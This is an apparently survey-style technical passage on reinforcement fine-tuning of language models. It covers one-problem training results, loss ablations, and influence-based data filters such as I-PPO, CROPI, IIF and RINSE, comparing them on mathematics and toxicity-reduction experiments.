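To find out how few problems a model needs, Wang and colleagues trained one on a single problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the same prompt, so the model still wrote 1,024 answers per step, or about two million over 2,000 steps. It would have trained on the same number of answers with 1,209 prompts. Supervised training on one worked solution would repeat the same text at every step, but here the model trains on its own answers, which change as it learns.

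They chose the problem by training for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied between passes. The top-ranked problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The answer on file is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model could already do most of the steps needed to solve it. Of 128 attempts, 58% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and 6% gave 12.8. If only 12.8 earned a reward, about 41% of the first groups of eight attempts would contain at least one rewarded answer, which is plenty to learn from.

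The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks before training, after training on the sail problem alone, and after training on all 1,209 problems. The last column is the gain from the one problem divided by the gain from all of them.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
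| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training the first model on a geometry problem gave a slightly higher average than training it on the sail problem, at 35.7, and training on both together gave 36.6. The geometry problem raised the score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on the full set. PPO gave similar results to GRPO.

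The trained models' scores are all somewhat inflated because the team saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same benchmarks. This favours the trained models over the untrained one, but it probably has little effect on the comparison between training on one problem and training on 1,209.

The model soon solved the sail problem almost every time, but its benchmark scores kept rising, by another 3.4 points on average between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, they rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Some of the remaining signal may have come from occasional wrong answers. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups of eight answers still contain at least one wrong answer, or about ten of the 128 groups in each step. When a group has a single wrong answer, the GRPO formula gives that answer an advantage of −2.65.

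Eventually the model's answers to the sail problem became a mixture of correct working and meaningless text in several languages. A log of these late answers would look like useless training data, but the model's answers to mathematics test problems stayed readable and accurate.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem with parts of the loss switched off. One part, the entropy term, pushes the model towards more varied text regardless of reward. Two others, weight decay and a penalty for moving away from the original model, limit how much training can change the model.

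| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No loss at all | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and the penalty only | 39.0% |
| Entropy term only | 63.4% |
| Weight decay, the penalty and the entropy term | 65.4% |
| Policy-gradient loss only | 71.8% |
| Full loss | 74.8% |
| Full loss, with 12.7 as the correct answer | 73.4% |
| Full loss, with 4 as the correct answer | 57.0% |
| Full loss, with a number the model never guesses | 64.4% |

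The untrained model scores 36.0% as downloaded but 39.6% after the training software saves it in a different number format, so a small part of the reported gain does not come from learning.

The entropy term accounts for a much larger part. It raised the score to 63.4% without any reward, so the model could achieve most of the improvement without being told whether its answers were right. The reward still mattered, since adding the policy-gradient loss with the answer on file, with everything else in place, raised the score from 65.4% to 74.8%. Rewarding the wrong answer 4, which the untrained model sometimes gives, lowered it to 57.0%. Rewarding a number that the model never guesses left it almost unchanged. Each score has a sampling error of about two points from the number of test questions alone, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

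The reward may have added nothing on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training it for ten steps with only the entropy term gave an average of 19.5, compared with 19.0 after one-problem training with rewards. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy term alone accounts for much less of the gain. It raised the average from 22.4 to 25.0, while one-problem training reached 40.2.

The main objection to the one-problem result is that the model may be learning to format its answers instead of learning mathematics. On one test problem, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues accept that better formatting may explain most of the gain from some problems and a similar share of the gain from the full set. They reply that other problems, including the one about the sail, clearly improve the model beyond formatting.

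Training on one problem also helped outside its own subject. The geometry problem raised the first model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Within mathematics, the subject of the problem did not reliably predict which subjects improved. The model scored 66.1% on number theory after training on one number theory problem and 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem.

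These results fit Wang and colleagues' view that the model already had most of the ability and that training made that ability easier to use. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), found that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects improved performance more than any single natural problem did.

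### When one problem is enough but not needed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, which is very different from leaving one problem out of the full training set. Of the 14 problems they tried, 12 raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. A problem whose recorded answer was wrong raised it by 18 points, and one that was too hard for the model raised it by 9.

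The twelve successful problems came from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, so hundreds of others would probably work too. If so, removing any one problem from the full set should barely change the final score, because the model could learn the same things from the rest. The team did not test this. A problem can therefore have a leave-one-out effect near zero even when training on it alone produces most of the gain.

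The same reasoning applies more strongly to single answers. In a one-problem run, the model produces about two million answers to the same prompt, and each step contains 128 separate groups of answers. Removing one correct answer could leave its group with no training signal, but the model would still learn to solve the problem from the other groups.

Engineers need to decide whether to look for harmful examples to remove or for a small set that is sufficient for training. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026) divides methods for finding a sufficient set into those that pick examples before training and those that reorder them during training. These methods often favour examples of medium difficulty. A model trained with GRPO learns most from problems it solves about half the time, and these problems change as the model improves.

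### Scoring answers in the current buffer

Shu and colleagues' method, I-PPO, filters answers during training. In each round, the model writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts. I-PPO then calculates

score = gradient of the PPO loss on the answer · average gradient of the loss on human-written solutions

The human-written solutions come from a separate validation set. A positive score means that a training step on the answer would also make these solutions more likely. I-PPO discards every answer with a negative score and weights each remaining answer by its score divided by the remaining answers' average score. For instance, if four answers score 6, 3, 1 and −2, it drops the last and gives the others weights of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3.

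IIF compares new data with the agent's own buffer, which fails if most of the buffer is misleading. I-PPO compares answers with human-written solutions instead. This avoids the problem as long as those solutions are good, but it also uses information that ordinary PPO does not. A correct answer that takes an unusual approach might get a low score because it doesn't resemble the human-written solutions.

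Shu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. Across the 15 model-dataset pairs in their main comparison, the share of correct answers averaged 7.3 percentage points higher with I-PPO than with PPO. The gain was 3.1 points when they took the most common of several answers to each question. I-PPO was significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons. However, the standard errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they appear to leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger.

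Randomly discarding half of the answers worked less well than I-PPO, so the scores were informative. The weights also helped. Calculating the scores took about 0.12 seconds per answer and about a minute per round. Later rounds were faster because more answers had negative scores, and training ended when no answers with positive scores were left.

To see what the filter removed, the team used GPT-4o to look for bad reasoning in answers that reached the correct result. GPT-4o agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 sampled answers. For the largest model on mathematics, it found flawed, nonsensical or missing steps in 29% of the correct answers with negative scores, compared with 12% of those with positive scores. The scores are therefore related to the quality of reasoning, but GPT-4o found no flaw in about 70% of the correct answers that I-PPO discarded.

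Like IIF's scores, I-PPO's scores leave out effects on all later rounds. An answer that makes a rare success more likely in the next round doesn't score higher for it unless training on that answer also moves the model towards the human-written solutions in the current round.

### Scoring prompts from stored answers

A prompt's score should ideally reflect the answers the current model would write to it, but generating those answers for a large pool of prompts takes a lot of computation. CROPI, a method from *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), estimates each prompt's influence without generating new answers. At the start of each training phase, it rescores the whole pool for the current model and selects the top 10% of prompts, then trains on them with GRPO.

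CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer training steps than training on all the prompts. CROPI also improved results on benchmarks that were not used to select prompts. Replacing its selection with random prompts in each phase clearly lowered performance. The reduction is in steps, not time, and calculating gradients for the whole pool still takes a noticeable amount of time.

Rescoring lets the selection change with the model, since a prompt that is too hard in one phase may become useful in the next. But the stored answers may overlap little with those the current model would write, especially on hard prompts, where the older model may never have succeeded. When CROPI calculates gradients, it leaves out prompts whose stored answers were all correct or all wrong. A prompt with no stored successes therefore gets no score, even if the current model has begun to solve it.

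Rege describes this kind of off-policy influence as a substitute for the recollection effect, not an estimate of it. It uses old answers to measure which prompts help the current objective, but it does not measure how removing a prompt would change the final model.

Rege's taxonomy also has a row for sample influence in reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). These methods retrace the path of training, or an approximation of it, to estimate a sample's effect on the final training reward. Rege considers them closer to the recollection effect because they measure influence through the end of training. However, they can measure the combined effect of every use of a sample, as ordinary leave-one-out retraining does. Retracing the path does not by itself account for the new answers that an altered model would write during training.

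The table compares these methods with the two filters from the PPO sections.

| Method | What it scores | Later data in the score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIF | A record or an answer | None after the current round | Return target for the current buffer |
| RINSE | One use of a record or an answer | Recorded buffers for the rest of the window | Return target for the last policy in the window |
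| I-PPO | An answer | None after the current update | Loss on human-written solutions |
| CROPI | A prompt | Stored answers from earlier policies | The training objective |
| RFT sample influence | A prompt, or one of its uses | The retraced path of training, or a proxy | Final training reward |

### Two tests on toxic language

IIF and RINSE can be compared more directly, because both were used to make the same language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, less toxic. During training, the model continued short prompts that tend to lead to offensive text, and a classifier rewarded harmless continuations. A different classifier then scored the trained models on toxic Wikipedia comments. It comes from a toolkit for Danish, so it may be less reliable on English text.

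Hu and colleagues report that IIF cut total runtime to about a quarter of standard PPO's. *RL-IF* reports that RINSE reduced test toxicity more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. But if these ratios were exactly three and two, IIF would be only 1.5 times as fast as standard PPO. The training curves in *RL-IF* also show IIF learning only slightly faster than standard PPO.

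The set-ups differed in many ways:

| | Hu and colleagues | *RL-IF* |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per round | 256 | 64 |
| Rounds | 109 | 300 |
| Passes over each buffer | 4 | 4 |
| Answers per update | 1 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Share of negative-scored answers that IIF removed | All | 10% |

The most important difference is probably the share of answers removed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, about half of the answers had negative scores, so removing all of them halved the work of updating the model. An average round took 45 seconds with IIF, compared with 88 for standard PPO. IIF also needed 49% as many rounds to converge, which together with the shorter rounds explains the fourfold reduction in training time. It converged to a higher reward than PPO.

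If half of the answers also had negative scores in *RL-IF*'s experiment, IIF removed only about 5% of the data there. Based on Hu and colleagues' timings, a round would then take about 86 seconds, nearly as long as with standard PPO. Even if IIF still needed only 49% as many rounds as PPO, it would be only 2.1 times as fast. About half of IIF's original advantage therefore came from training on less data per round, and a 10% filter loses most of that benefit.

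The two papers also measured speed differently. The fourfold figure is for reaching convergence, whereas *RL-IF* measured how long each method took to reach the lowest test toxicity that standard PPO achieved. Hu and colleagues' IIF matched standard PPO's performance in 17% of the time, which is almost six times as fast. When both papers are compared on the time taken to match standard PPO, their results for IIF differ by more than the headline figures suggest.

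Smaller buffers may have made IIF's scores less reliable, because the average direction of 64 answers is noisier than that of 256 and a single large gradient affects it more. *RL-IF* trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and penalized changes to the policy instead of using PPO's clipping rule. Either choice could change how much filtering helps.

The choice of target also matters. For the language model, Hu and colleagues replaced their usual return target with one that treats each answer as a whole and uses the advantage estimate at its last token, where the classifier's reward arrives. With the usual target, IIF learned faster at first but ended at the same level as standard PPO. If the later comparison used the usual target, that could explain part of IIF's weaker result.

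RINSE used a window of two rounds here, shorter than the limit of five in the control tasks. Each training step took about 1.5 times as long as with standard PPO, but RINSE was three times as fast overall because it needed less than a quarter as many steps. Reducing toxicity didn't obviously lower the quality of the text. At the same level of toxicity, text from the RINSE model was slightly more varied than text from the standard model and no less fluent, as measured with a separate language model.

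A fairer comparison would run both filters with the same buffer size and target, and tune the share of answers each one removes. *RL-IF* used 10% for both filters, which may suit one better than the other.

### Measuring the collection channel in a language model

The toxicity experiments and Shu and colleagues' tests compared whole filtered runs with unfiltered ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from filtering's effect on the data the model later collected. *RL-IF* ran removal tests with newly collected data, but not on the language model.

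A team could separate the channels by removing one answer and continuing training from the same checkpoint twice, once on the original model's recorded answers and once on the altered model's own. For GRPO, they would need to decide whether to recalculate the advantages in the removed answer's group. They would also need to repeat the runs many times, as with the PPO agents.

The first link in the collection channel takes much less computation to measure, because it requires only one training update with the answer and one without it. An engineer can then ask both models the same question many times and compare their success rates. If the answer raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, about 580 attempts from each model are enough to make the difference twice its standard error.

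The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. If the success rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%, each model needs about 160,000 attempts. One of the 1,024 answers in a step of Wang and colleagues' training may well have an effect this small. The test is therefore most practical for removing a whole group, or the only correct answer to a hard problem when the batch is small. In those cases, the engineer can check whether the model becomes less likely to succeed on its next visit before starting a longer run to see whether the difference lasts.
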